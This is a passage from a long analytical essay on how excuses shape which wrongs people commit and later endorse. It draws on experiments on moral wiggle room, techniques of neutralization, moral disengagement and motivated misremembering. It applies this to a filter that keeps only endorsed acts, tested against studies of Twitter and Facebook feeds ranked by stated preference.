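| Student | Red Cross | 40% |
| Red Cross | Student | 60% |

The first two rows show that students were no more cautious with the charity's money than with their own. They became more worried about risk to the donation and less worried about risk to their own money only when they had to choose between giving and keeping. Both changes led them to keep more money.

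A 5% chance that the charity would get nothing reduced the value students placed on its lottery by 8% when the alternative was a sure donation, but by 32% when the alternative was money for themselves. Students who would give up $10 of their own money for a donation that was certain to arrive would give up, on average, only about $6.80 if it was 95% certain.

Exley also found that individuals were fairly consistent. Students who were more selfish when there was no risk were more likely to use risk as an excuse, and those who used risk as an excuse were more likely to avoid finding out whether their choice would hurt someone else. Her results were similar when the money went to another participant instead of a charity. In a follow-up, Marie Claire Villeval and colleagues found that people use ambiguity, where nobody tells them the odds, about as much as they use risk to excuse not giving.

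Haisley and Weber (2010) had already shown that ambiguity could serve as an excuse. According to Ridout, their participants could choose either moderate prizes for themselves and a stranger, or a large prize for themselves and a lottery between small prizes for the stranger. They tended to choose the fairer division when they knew the lottery's odds and the selfish one when they didn't, although the stranger's possible prizes were just as small. Haisley and Weber rejected the explanation that participants liked ambiguity and assumed the stranger would too, because participants who had to choose directly between known and unknown odds preferred the known ones.

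People can also excuse themselves by not finding out what their choices do to others. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money another receives. In the basic version, the options were $6 for oneself and $1 for the other person, or $5 for each, according to Marginal Revolution's blog post about the paper, *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006). Most people chose the equal split. When participants could stay uncertain about how their choices would affect the other person, they were significantly less generous. In another version, two people chose together and the recipient lost out only if both chose selfishly. Each was then much more likely to choose selfishly, since neither would be solely to blame.

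Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who choose fairly do so mainly because they "intrinsically dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or others". Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment on ignorance in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title as the original paper. They used a double-blind design that also controlled for other explanations, and again found that people chose to remain ignorant and became less fair. Exley mentions a limitation, reported by van der Weele and colleagues in 2014, concerning situations where people are returning a favour or an injury.

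These studies mostly involve small decisions about money or seating, made by volunteers who knew they were taking part in research. They show that having an excuse can change what people do, but they don't show how much of the nepotism or fraud in working life depends on one.

### Excuses formed before the act

Two of the experiments varied the order of events. Their results are hard to explain if people do as they please and make up a reason later, a simpler account that might seem to fit the results so far.

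Ridout describes two experiments that Gneezy and co-authors reported in 2016. In one, participants judged which of several jokes was the funniest, and the writers of the jokes could offer to pay the judge for choosing theirs. In the other, participants acted as investment advisers to a client who knew nothing about the available assets, and were offered money to recommend a particular one. The bribes affected decisions in both experiments, but only if participants saw the bribes before they evaluated the options. A judge who had already decided which joke was funniest did not switch to one that paid better. Ridout interprets this to mean that people felt able to take the larger bribe only if they could convince themselves that the option it rewarded was the best, which is much harder once they have formed an honest opinion.

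Haisley and Weber found a similar effect when they had participants choose between known and unknown odds just before dividing the money. Participants mostly revealed that they disliked unknown odds, and then tended not to use them as an excuse for the selfish division. An earlier opinion about jokes or choice between lotteries should not have made so much difference if excuses were only made up afterwards. People do also make up excuses later, but these experiments show that the lack of an excuse beforehand can prevent an act.

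The manager could likewise score every applicant for fit before learning that her nephew had applied. If she had given the outsider a higher score and cared about being able to justify her decision, she would hire the outsider. The record would then contain a fair appointment by someone who would still have liked to favour her family.

### What reaches the record

The effect of excuses on the record has the same form as the effect of the filter. Let n_x be the number of occasions on which people are tempted to do some wrong and have an excuse for it, and d_x the fraction of those occasions on which they go ahead. Let n_u and d_u be the same quantities for occasions without an excuse. The odds of excused to unexcused wrongs in the unfiltered record are then

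p_x / p_u = (n_x / n_u) · (d_x / d_u)

Suppose the 80 excused and 120 unexcused wrongs in the invented record came from 500 temptations. People had an excuse on 100 of these occasions and went ahead on 80 of them. On the other 400, they had no excuse and went ahead only 120 times. The odds that a tempted person had an excuse were 1 to 4, but the odds that a recorded wrong was excused are 2 to 3. The ratio of d_x to d_u, 0.8 to 0.3, has multiplied the odds by about 2.7. The filter then multiplies them by another 8.5, to 17 to 3. But the more excuses have already affected what people do, the fewer unexcused wrongs are left for the filter to remove.

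Both choice models assume that people never do anything they can't justify. If that were true, d_u would be zero and every wrong in the record would be an excused one. The manager's shouting is a counterexample, because she had no excuse for it even at the time. Ridout says her model applies when people care about justifying their decisions to observers or to their "better selves", and someone who loses her temper over an invoice is not in that situation. The models are more plausible for conduct that people have time to think about, such as hiring, dividing money or recommending an investment. Nepotism is this kind of wrong, so its frequency in the record is likely to depend on how often an excuse was available.

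This also means that some good acts are in the record only because no excuse was available. If Snyder and colleagues were right, some of the people who sat with the disabled person when both rooms showed the same film would have preferred not to. A record of their choices would make them look considerate. If the rooms had shown different films, the same people would have appeared to avoid the disabled person, or perhaps just to prefer the other film.

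### What choices alone can reveal

An observer who sees only what people choose can sometimes work out what they want. Dee picked work from the menu of three, so she could justify it there. She could therefore also justify it on the shorter menu, but there she picked the film, so she must like the film better than work. In general, if someone chooses y from a longer menu and x from a shorter one, and the shorter menu includes y and has no options that the longer one lacks, then they prefer x to y.

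This inference works only if Dee's choices conflict. If they never did, they would fit a model in which she could justify exactly one option on each menu, and so would be compatible with any preference. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore suggest favouring models that assume no more psychological constraints than the choices require. For a consistent person, this gives the ordinary conclusion that she likes what she chooses. The rule is reasonable for an economist, but it would give the wrong answer about someone who behaves well only because she never comes across an excuse she can use.

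Even inconsistent choices may leave the main question open. Cherepanov and colleagues show this by applying their model to Snyder's experiment. They imagine one person who chooses as follows:

- film 1 alone over film 2 alone
- film 1 with the disabled person over film 1 alone
- film 2 alone over film 1 with the disabled person
- film 2 alone when all three options are available

Snyder's participants never faced the last of these menus, so that choice is an assumption. The choices form a cycle, which suggests that something besides liking affects them. On the natural interpretation, the person likes watching film 1 alone best, then watching film 2 alone, and likes sitting with the disabled person least, but cannot justify avoiding that person when the films are the same.

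A second model fits the same four choices. The person most wants to sit with the disabled person, then to see film 1 alone, and least wants to see film 2 alone. When both film 2 alone and the disabled person's company are available, she can justify choosing only film 2 alone. Otherwise, she can justify any option. This psychology would be strange and hard to explain naturally, but since it fits the choices, they do not by themselves show any aversion to disabled people.

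To decide between the two models, an observer needs to assume which choices the person could have justified. If she could have justified watching film 1 with the disabled person when the alternative was film 2 alone, she avoided the company because she wanted to. If she could have justified watching film 1 alone when the same film was showing in both rooms, she chose the company because she liked it. Snyder's conclusion depends on finding the first assumption more believable, as most people probably would.

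Ridout's stricter requirements rule out the strange model without such an assumption. Suppose the person liked film 2 alone least, as in that model, but still chose it from all three options. She must have been unable to justify either of the others, so every respectable preference would have to rank film 2 alone first. But then she could never justify choosing film 1 alone over film 2 alone, which she did. The strange model is therefore impossible if every rationale is a consistent ranking, and Ridout recovers the aversion that Snyder and colleagues inferred. This result depends on that requirement, and people's excuses don't always follow a consistent ranking.

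We can also learn more by observing people when they feel less pressure to justify themselves. Ridout cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues (2010) in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when an agent carried them out. She also shows how to compare choices in two settings, such as when the disabled stranger can see the person choosing a room and when he can't. If the chooser picks the empty room only when he can't see her, presumably her taste is the same in both settings but her excuse doesn't work in front of him.

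People's own statements can also supply some of the missing information. In an example from Cherepanov and colleagues, Dee says that people should help the needy, which is evidence that she could justify a small donation. Evidence about what people can justify can also count against their theory. In a study of university fundraising that they discuss, some donors gave when asked for a small contribution but gave nothing when offered a choice between a small and a large one. Most people can surely justify a small gift in either case, so Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that rationalization is a poor explanation of what those donors did.

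The answers an endorsement filter collects are evidence of this kind. When the manager says she stands by hiring her nephew, she shows that she accepts some justification for ranking him first, but not that she hired him for that reason. Someone who watched film 2 alone could stand by her choice just as sincerely whether she went for the film or to avoid the person in the wheelchair.

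## Which wrongs people stand by afterwards and which they regret

People do not always go on believing the excuses they act on. A man can talk himself into driving home after three drinks and be appalled the next morning. An endorsement filter relies on this later judgement, so its effect depends on which excuses people still believe when asked.

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle sorts wrongdoers by whether they regret what they did. The self-indulgent man pursues excessive pleasures by choice and for their own sake. He is unlikely to repent, so Aristotle calls him incurable. The weak-willed man pursues the same pleasures against his own judgement and regrets it. Aristotle compares vice to consumption, because both are continuous, and weakness of will to epilepsy, because both come and go.

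The weak-willed man and the self-indulgent man may do exactly the same things. Aristotle quotes a joke that the people of Miletus are not stupid but do what stupid people do, and he says that weak-willed people, similarly, are not unjust but do unjust things. Since a record of situations and actions isn't enough to distinguish the two men, an endorsement filter also uses their own judgments of what they did. It then deletes the weak-willed man's excesses, which he regrets, and keeps the self-indulgent man's, which he stands by. For Aristotle, vice accords with a person's deliberate choice, so even a filter that worked perfectly would remove weakness of will and keep vice.

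The filter works well for the weak-willed man. His principles are sound, so removing his lapses leaves a record of someone close to the man he wants to be. But Aristotle thought him easier to reform than the self-indulgent man, who is convinced that he is right, so the filter removes the wrongs that people are most likely to correct without help.

The manager who hired her nephew fits neither description. She believes jobs should go to the best applicant, which is a sound principle, but she has no regrets because she doesn't think she broke it. To understand her case, we need to explain how people can break a rule they believe in and not regret it.

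### Breaking a rule and still believing in it

Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, argued that many juvenile delinquents feel guilt or shame. Delinquents also often admire honest people and have rules about whom they may rob. Sykes and Matza used this to dispute other sociologists' claim that delinquents belong to a subculture whose values are the reverse of respectable society's. They argued that a boy who thought stealing was right would react to arrest with indignation, as a conscientious objector might. They admitted that much of the evidence for guilt came from the impressions of people who worked with young offenders.

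Sykes and Matza begin their explanation with the fact that moral rules have exceptions. The rule against killing does not protect an enemy soldier in combat, and criminal law accepts pleas such as necessity and self-defence. Delinquents add exceptions that neither the law nor most other people would accept. Sykes and Matza call these additions techniques of neutralization and describe five.

| Technique | Typical words | An act it might cover |
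|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it" | A theft that a boy puts down to bad companions |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody" | Taking a car, which he calls borrowing it |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them" | Stealing from a "crooked" shopkeeper |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me" | A burglary, which he answers by calling the police corrupt |
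| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself" | Lying to protect a friend |

The techniques probably differ in how often they lead someone to stand by an act. A boy who says the shopkeeper had it coming claims that the theft was justified, and a boy who says he lied for a friend claims the same about the lie. Both might well endorse what they did. A boy who calls the police corrupt doesn't defend his burglary at all. One who blames his companions for a theft claims only that it wasn't his fault, and he may wish it had never happened.

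People may not believe even their better excuses. Sykes and Matza write that neutralization makes a violation "acceptable" if not "right", and that guilt often returns when someone calls the delinquent to account. A filter that accepts only yes or no would treat grudging endorsement the same as proud endorsement.

### How people stop condemning themselves

*Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) applies a similar idea to soldiers, officials and business people. In Bandura's theory, people usually follow their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. When they morally disengage, they still hold those standards but prevent the self-condemnation. Bandura groups the ways of doing this by what the person reinterprets: the act, their part in it, its effects or its victims.

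People can reinterpret a wrong as serving a moral purpose. Paul Hill, a Presbyterian minister, killed a doctor and his elderly assistant outside an abortion clinic and said that God's law required him to defend the helpless. People can also give the act a milder name, as government agencies did when they called dismissing staff "career alternative enhancement". Or they can compare it with something worse. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement* gives the example of someone who says that their product kills people, but fewer than cigarettes do.

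People can reinterpret their own part in a wrong by passing responsibility to others or sharing it with them. In an example from Ethics Unwrapped, a company says that silly environmental regulations forced it to hide its violations. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in 126 executions and said that he wasn't the executioner.

People can also ignore the effects of their actions. Frank Terpil, an arms dealer who supplied torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, avoided finding out what customers did with his goods. People may also blame victims for provoking the harm or think of them as less than human. Greek torturers, for example, called their victims "worms".

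Bandura considers reinterpreting the act the most effective method, because it can replace self-condemnation with self-approval. Hill took pride in the killings as a duty, and would surely have stood by them. The guard's story made his part in the executions smaller but not admirable, so it is harder to predict whether he would stand by it. If Bandura is right, an endorsement filter should be more likely to let through wrongs that people commit for a cause than wrongs for which they merely feel less responsible.

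The guard's feelings also changed with repetition. At first he thought about the executions after he got home. Then the thoughts would go away, and eventually the work was "just another job". Bandura argues that people typically come to do serious harm gradually, becoming less troubled each time. If so, a filter might remove someone's first few wrongs of a certain kind and keep the later ones, which would make the habit look more settled than it was.

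Bandura also reports evidence that moral disengagement is associated with less regret. Children who readily disengaged felt little guilt over harmful conduct and were quick to turn to aggression. Other researchers found that adolescents who differed widely in delinquency did not differ in their abstract moral values. Asking people about their principles would therefore reveal little about who would excuse a theft.

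### What makes an excuse easier to believe

Distance from the victim can make a wrong easier to excuse. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, which Bandura cites, participants became less willing to follow orders to hurt someone as that person's pain became more evident. Sykes and Matza argue that offenders can more easily forget they have a victim when the victim is absent or unknown, as is often the case in property crime.

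Blaming the victim can also mean that the person who did the harm hears fewer objections. Bandura notes that observers think less of victims they hold partly responsible, and that victims may come to blame themselves.

Sharing the work has a similar effect. People who each do a small part of a harmful task focus on the details of their own job, and members of a group can blame most of the harm on the others. Bandura points out that Terpil's trade depended on manufacturers, shippers, bankers and former officials who could all see themselves as doing legitimate business.

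An excuse also needs other people to accept it. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define norms by the approval and disapproval that a community conventionally expresses. They observe that a shared sense of what is appropriate usually helps people live together but can also stabilize bad behaviour. For example, Mark Twain, who grew up in the slave state of Missouri, recalled having no aversion to slavery as a schoolboy because he heard nobody condemn it and local preachers taught that God approved of it (quoted in Holton, *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*).

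However, a person's circle does not fully determine what feels wrong to him. When Twain was ten, he saw a man kill an enslaved worker by throwing a lump of iron ore at his head. Twain believed the man had a right to do it, yet felt it was wrong, though he could not have explained why. Nobody in the village approved of the killing, but people said little about it.

The manager's two acts differ in all these respects, regardless of which did more harm. The manager will probably never see the rejected applicant again, whereas the clerk was standing in front of her. Other people may have approved the appointment, but she did the shouting alone. "Fit" is vague enough to cover almost any candidate, while the rule against shouting at staff leaves little to interpret. Her colleagues accept her reason for the hire but would not accept one for the outburst.

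### Remembering a selfish act as a fairer one

People may also stand by an act because they remember it as better than it was. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, with five experiments and 3,190 participants. Each participant decided five times how to split money, each time with a different anonymous partner. In a surprise test later, the experimenters asked how much the participant had given on average, and paid a bonus for an accurate answer.

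In four of the experiments, participants first said how much they personally thought was fair to give. The table compares those whose average giving then fell below this amount with those whose average giving matched or exceeded it. The effect size is the difference between remembered and actual generosity, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Gave less than they thought fair | Effect size | Met their own standard | Effect size |
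|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.54 | 165 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 143 | 0.30 | 461 | 0.04 |
| 4a | 231 | 0.40 | 478 | 0.02 |

Only the participants who gave less than they thought was fair remembered being more generous than they were. Those who gave little but thought it was fair showed no significant bias.

Participants who gave more than they thought fair did not remember giving less than they had. They should have if people had forgotten what they gave and guessed from what they believed was fair. Carlson and colleagues then had new participants make the same transfers as earlier ones, and told them they were not responsible for the amounts. Some felt responsible anyway. Among those whose transfers fell short of their own standard, the ones who felt some responsibility remembered being more generous than they had been (an effect of 0.50), but the ones who felt none did not (0.05).

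These results complicate the objection to the filter. The people who misremembered had broken their own standards, so we would expect them to regret what they did. But a false memory could lead them to stand by an act they have no excuse for, because they would be endorsing the more generous act they remember. Suppose this raised the endorsement rate for unexcused wrongs in the invented record from 0.10 to 0.20. The filter would then keep 24 of them instead of 12. This would weaken the selection effect, since excused wrongs would make up 74% of the wrongs that passed instead of 85%, but only because more unexcused wrongs got through, raising the total from 80 to 92.

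Carlson and colleagues measured memory, not endorsement, and the selfish acts were minor and anonymous. They suggest that people may remember serious wrongs for a long time, especially if someone else was there, so the manager is unlikely to forget that she shouted. Only 64 of the 143 participants who fell short in the third experiment made any error in recalling what they did. Carlson and colleagues also can't fully rule out that some remembered correctly and lied, although lying would have cost them money.

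### Believing oneself to be a good person

Most people have a high opinion of their own morals, which may affect how they judge particular acts. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) analysed online ratings from 270 people, who scored themselves and the average person on 30 traits. Ten of the traits were moral, ten concerned competence and drive, and ten concerned sociability. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their own honesty at 5.93 on average and the average person's at 4.44.

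Some of this gap could be reasonable. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so a cautious judge would rate strangers closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay used the similarity of participants' self-ratings to estimate how much of the gap this caution could justify. For moral traits, it justified almost none. By this measure, 90% of participants irrationally inflated their moral qualities, compared with 81% for competence and drive and 50% for sociability. Tappin and McKay also cite a finding that violent criminals consider themselves more moral than law-abiding members of the public.

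The study did not measure behaviour, so it can't show that the participants were less honest than they claimed. It is also unclear how such beliefs affect how people behave. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* describes conflicting results, including studies that found no effect and one in which people behaved better after gaining a sense of superiority by criticizing someone else.

A belief in one's own goodness would favour excused wrongs only if it mattered more in unclear cases. This is plausible, because earlier research that Tappin and McKay cite found that people flatter themselves most about traits that are desirable and ambiguous. The manager can interpret "fair" to include hiring for fit, but she would find it much harder to interpret "respectful" to include shouting at a clerk.

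### A disputed case: eating meat

It can be hard to tell an excused wrong from a permissible act. In *Rationalizing meat consumption* (2015), Jared Piazza and colleagues found that 83% to 91% of the reasons people gave for eating meat amounted to saying that it is natural, normal, necessary or nice. Meat-eaters who agreed more strongly with such claims tended to feel less guilty about what they ate, and people who agreed with them tended to attribute less of a mind to animals.

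Peter Singer and many other philosophers argue that eating meat is usually wrong, at least when it comes from farms where animals suffer. Others think that humans may eat animals, or may do so if farmers treat them well. Piazza and colleagues found that people who hold certain beliefs tend to feel less guilt about eating meat. This can't settle which view is right, because the same would be the case if those beliefs were true.

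Eating meat meets all the conditions that help people excuse what they do. The animal died somewhere else, other people killed it, and most diners' friends eat meat too. But many innocent purchases also meet these conditions, so meeting them doesn't show that eating meat is wrong.

The filter would keep most meals with meat in the record, since most people who eat meat see nothing wrong with it. Two inspectors looking at the same endorsement rates could disagree about how bad the result is. Suppose 200 of the 800 good acts in the invented record were meals with meat. An inspector who thinks eating meat is wrong would say that filtering raised the share of excused wrongs from 28% to 31%. An inspector who disagrees would give the earlier figures of 8.0% and 8.1%.

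### Good acts that people disown

The filter also makes the opposite mistake, removing good acts that people regret. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses an episode in Twain's novel in which Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has never questioned the morality he grew up with, so he comes to believe that he is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck finds that he can't give Jim up and says that the man is white. Afterwards he feels bad, because he believes he has done wrong.

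Huck feels terrible after lying to protect Jim, because he believes he has done wrong. Bennett points out that Huck has arguments only for betraying Jim, and against them he has his sympathy for a friend, which he regards as weakness. If someone had asked Huck whether he stood by the lie, he would probably have said no, and the filter would have deleted the act that kept Jim free.

The wording of the question might affect which acts the filter removes. Huck decides that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. If he had been asked only how he felt, the filter might therefore have removed either act. If he had been asked what he thought was right, it would have removed the rescue, and would have kept the betrayal if he had gone through with it.

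Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who told his generals that exterminating the Jews was a page of glory in their history. Bennett thinks Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overcame it on principle. Holton disputes this, noting that Himmler said in the same speech that decency was owed only to "our own blood". In either case, Himmler stood by what he did, so a filter that keeps endorsed behaviour would have kept it.

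Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, whose 1999 discussion Holton quotes, call Huck's case inverse akrasia. Akrasia is Greek for weakness of will, and here the weakness leads to the right act. Arpaly's more everyday example is a young admirer of Ayn Rand who believes that selfishness is right but isn't selfish. A filter that removes acts people do against their own judgement would remove the young Randian's kindnesses along with the cases that worried Aristotle, such as the drinker's binges.

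Holton doubts that Huck sees his act as simply wrong. When Twain read the episode on tour in the 1890s, he planned to introduce it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton takes this to mean that loyalty to Jim already seems moral to Huck, even though his conscience condemns it. If so, whether Huck would endorse the act may be less certain than Bennett's account suggests. Arpaly has written that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly.

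Philosophers also disagree about whether Huck deserves credit. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) argues that he does, and reports that James Montmarquet thinks he does not, because Huck never believed that he should help Jim. An endorsement filter loses a good example in either case, since Jim is just as free whether or not Huck deserves credit.

A novel can't show how often people disown good acts, but the appeal to higher loyalties suggests some likely cases. A boy who tells the police about a friend's burglary may be ashamed of it for years. A manager who turns down her nephew for a job may feel that she has let her family down. If the same loyalty makes people defend favouritism and regret being fair, the filter will keep examples of favouritism and remove some of the best counterexamples.

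Suppose a record contains 100 appointments in which a manager's relative was the weaker candidate. In 80 cases the manager hired the relative, and 85% of those managers stand by it. In the other 20 the manager hired the stronger candidate, but half of these managers feel disloyal enough to disown the decision. The filter keeps 68 of the unfair appointments and 10 of the fair ones, so the proportion that went to relatives rises from 80% to 87%, even though the filter deletes more unfair appointments (12) than fair ones (10).

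The table below lists the answers people would probably give about each kind of conduct, inferred from the theories and experiments rather than measured.

| Conduct | Moral standing | Likely answer | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decency | Good | Stands by it | Keeps it |
| A lapse against one's own judgement, such as shouting at a clerk | Wrong | Regrets it | Drops it |
| Excess that someone pursues by choice | Wrong | Stands by it | Keeps it |
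| A wrong with a respectable story, such as hiring a nephew for "fit" | Wrong | Stands by it, sometimes grudgingly | Mostly keeps it |
| A wrong that someone does for a cause | Wrong | Stands by it with pride | Keeps it |
| A wrong that someone blames on companions or orders | Wrong | Denies responsibility | Depends on the question |
| Minor unfairness that someone remembers as fairer | Wrong | May stand by the version they remember | Keeps some of it |
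| Eating meat | Disputed | Mostly stands by it | Mostly keeps it |
| A good act against one's own principles or loyalties, such as Huck's lie | Good | Disowns it | Drops it |

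## Evidence from feeds ranked by what users say they want

Social media companies already face a version of the choice between learning from everything people do and learning only from what they approve of. Most companies mainly use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to click on, share or reply to them. Stated-preference ranking instead orders posts by what users say they want to see. Comparing the two on real feeds is the nearest existing test of an endorsement filter. If the objection is right, stated-preference ranking should remove the bad content that users are ashamed to want but keep the bad content that their social circle finds acceptable.

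### What Twitter's algorithm promoted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter in February 2023. Its algorithm predicted whether a user would reply to a post, retweet it or linger on it, among other kinds of engagement. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for them. They also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects whom people decided to follow, without any prediction of what will hold their attention.

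The two feeds shared two or three posts on average, so a typical participant judged about 18 posts, shown in random order. For each post, participants reported which emotions the author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. If they considered a post political, they also said which way it leaned, how it made them feel about the left and the right, and whether it expressed anger, frustration or hostility towards the opposite side. Many people took part more than once, which produced 1,730 sets of answers.

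Milli and colleagues found that people posting in the engagement feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations across all posts and 0.75 among political ones. The engagement feed was also more partisan and more hostile, both by 0.24 standard deviations. About 44% of its political posts attacked the opposite side, compared with 37% in the chronological feed. Readers felt angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. They also felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and a little better about their own side, by 0.08.

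People rated the engagement feed only slightly above the chronological one overall (0.06), and they rated its political posts below those in the chronological feed (−0.18). They did not want 22% of the political posts that the algorithm chose, compared with 16% of those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. What people did therefore differed from what they approved of, and an endorsement filter can help only where the two differ.

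### Re-ranking the same posts by approval

Milli and colleagues then worked out what each participant's feed would have looked like if it had been ranked by approval. They gave a post 1 point if the participant wanted posts like it, 0 if indifferent, and −1 if the participant did not want them. The ten posts with the most points made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. Participants said they wanted almost two-thirds of the posts they saw, or about 11 out of 18, so the new feed consisted mostly of posts they had said they wanted. It was close to what an endorsement filter would keep if it were applied to posts instead of actions.

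The table compares this feed and two others with the chronological feed. The figures are differences measured in standard deviations, except in the last row. The last column describes a variant that also penalizes posts for hostility.

| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
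| Partisanship of posts | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility towards the opposite side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| How much readers wanted the posts | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Political posts attacking the reader's opponents | 34% | 33% | 17% |

Ranking by approval made the feed less hostile than ranking by engagement. The proportion of all posts that attacked one side or the other fell from 11.6% to 9.3%. But almost all of the improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 34% of political posts in the engagement feed and 33% in the approval feed. The feed also became less partisan, mainly because readers saw fewer posts from the other side. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers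 feel about either side.

The objection predicts this pattern. Total hostility fell, as the number of wrongs did in the invented record, but a larger share of what remained was the kind people approve of. A designer who measured only total hostility would report a success, and a reader would mainly notice that people had stopped insulting her side.

Approval also explains less of the improvement over the engagement feed than it seems to. Half of the candidate posts came from the chronological feed, in which only 8.5% of posts were hostile, so about 10% of all candidates were hostile. Picking ten of them at random would have achieved more than half of the reduction from 11.6% to 9.3%. Including chronological posts also explains some of the fall in attacks on the reader's own side, because fewer of them came from the other side. Among left-leaning users, for example, 16% of political posts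 in the engagement feed leaned right, compared with 8% in the chronological feed. Approval still had an effect of its own, because the re-ranked feed contained a smaller proportion of posts from the other side than either of the original feeds.

The variant in the last column takes half a point from any post that expresses hostility towards the opposite side. A hostile post that the reader wants then scores 0.5, still above any post the reader feels indifferent about, so the deduction affects only the order of posts that the reader rated equally. Even so, it cut the proportion of political posts attacking the reader's opponents from 33% to 17%, and readers wanted the resulting feed just as much.

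This result would be hard to explain if readers strongly wanted attacks on their opponents. Many had other posts available that they had also said they wanted. Milli and colleagues describe readers as tolerant of hostility towards the other side but not towards their own, and tolerance is enough for a post to pass a filter that requires only a yes. However, the deduction for hostility works because somebody other than the reader has decided that hostility is bad, and an endorsement filter was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

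### Racial and religious bias on Facebook

A study of Facebook came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that people show more prejudice when they choose quickly, and that algorithms trained on quick choices pick up the difference. They express this as

P(engage) = logistic(u · (1 − b·g))

Here u is how much the user would value a post, and g is 1 if the post comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise. The logistic function turns the result into a probability. The bias b makes a worthwhile post from an outsider less likely to get a click, and Agan and colleagues assume b is larger for quick choices than for slow ones. They treat u as the user's real preference and b as a fault in how the user acts on it.

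They tested the idea with 662 American Facebook users, who shared their screens with an interviewer. Participants went through the first 60 items in their News Feed and rated each post from a person on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see", while the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Facebook placed posts from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts from people of other races. The users' ratings showed no significant preference for posts from either group.

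In a subgroup of 104 participants, posts by people of the user's own race made up 45% of the ten posts users most wanted, 51% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Ranking by what these users said they wanted would have reduced the bias, while ranking by their reactions and comments would have increased it.

Agan and colleagues also examined People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users in a separate survey said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The researchers detected no racial bias in the suggestions shown to 436 participants, and could rule out an advantage of more than about a fifth of a place. They repeated both audits with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed favoured the user's own religion by 1.11 places. They again detected no bias in friend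 suggestions, but with the smaller sample they could not rule out a gap of up to 0.84 places.

The comparison between the two Facebook algorithms is suggestive at best because, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully users choose. They also asked how familiar each suggested friend was, which is a weak substitute for asking whether the user wanted to add that person.

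Their laboratory experiments isolate the effect of haste better, but the results are mixed. Participants chose films recommended by strangers whose names suggested their race and gender. In the first experiment, with 981 people, participants favoured recommendations from their own group by 1.4 percentage points when they had plenty of time and by 3.1 points when they had to hurry. In the second, with 753 white men, the figures were 0.8 points with plenty of time and 0.5 in a hurry, and neither differed significantly from zero. Yet in both experiments, an algorithm trained on the hurried choices showed more bias than one trained on the unhurried choices. Such an algorithm averages over many people's choices, so it can reveal a bias too slight to detect in the choices themselves.

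A larger experiment may not settle the matter. Agan (2025), in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, planned to repeat the film task with 1,600 white men in July 2025. The registration lists 2.1 percentage points as the smallest effect of haste the design could be expected to detect. The effect in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so a null result would not rule out an effect that small.

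### Prejudice that people disown and prejudice that they accept

Milli and colleagues note the contrast with the Facebook study. They suggest that favouring one's own political side is partly a considered preference as well as a reflex. Agan and colleagues take racial and religious favouritism to be a reflex. If both are right, asking people what they want would remove the racial bias but leave the political one.

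The objection about excuses may explain the difference. Many people would be ashamed to find that they scroll past their Black friends' posts, and few would defend it. Anger at political opponents is easier to justify, because people can say that the opponents are doing harm. Sykes and Matza's delinquents excused themselves in the same way, by saying that their victims deserved it. The reader's friends probably also feel the anger and pass on the same posts. On this reading, filtering by what users approve of removes the prejudices they are ashamed of but keeps those their circle accepts.

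The reading holds whether or not the Facebook users answered honestly. They might have hidden a racial preference from the interviewer, although Agan and colleagues think this unlikely. Participants did not know the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked about its purpose guessed it. Hiding a bias would also have meant keeping track of their ratings for each group over dozens of posts. But an endorsement filter uses only the answers, so if people hide a prejudice because they know others would disapprove, the filter removes it just as it would if they sincerely rejected it.

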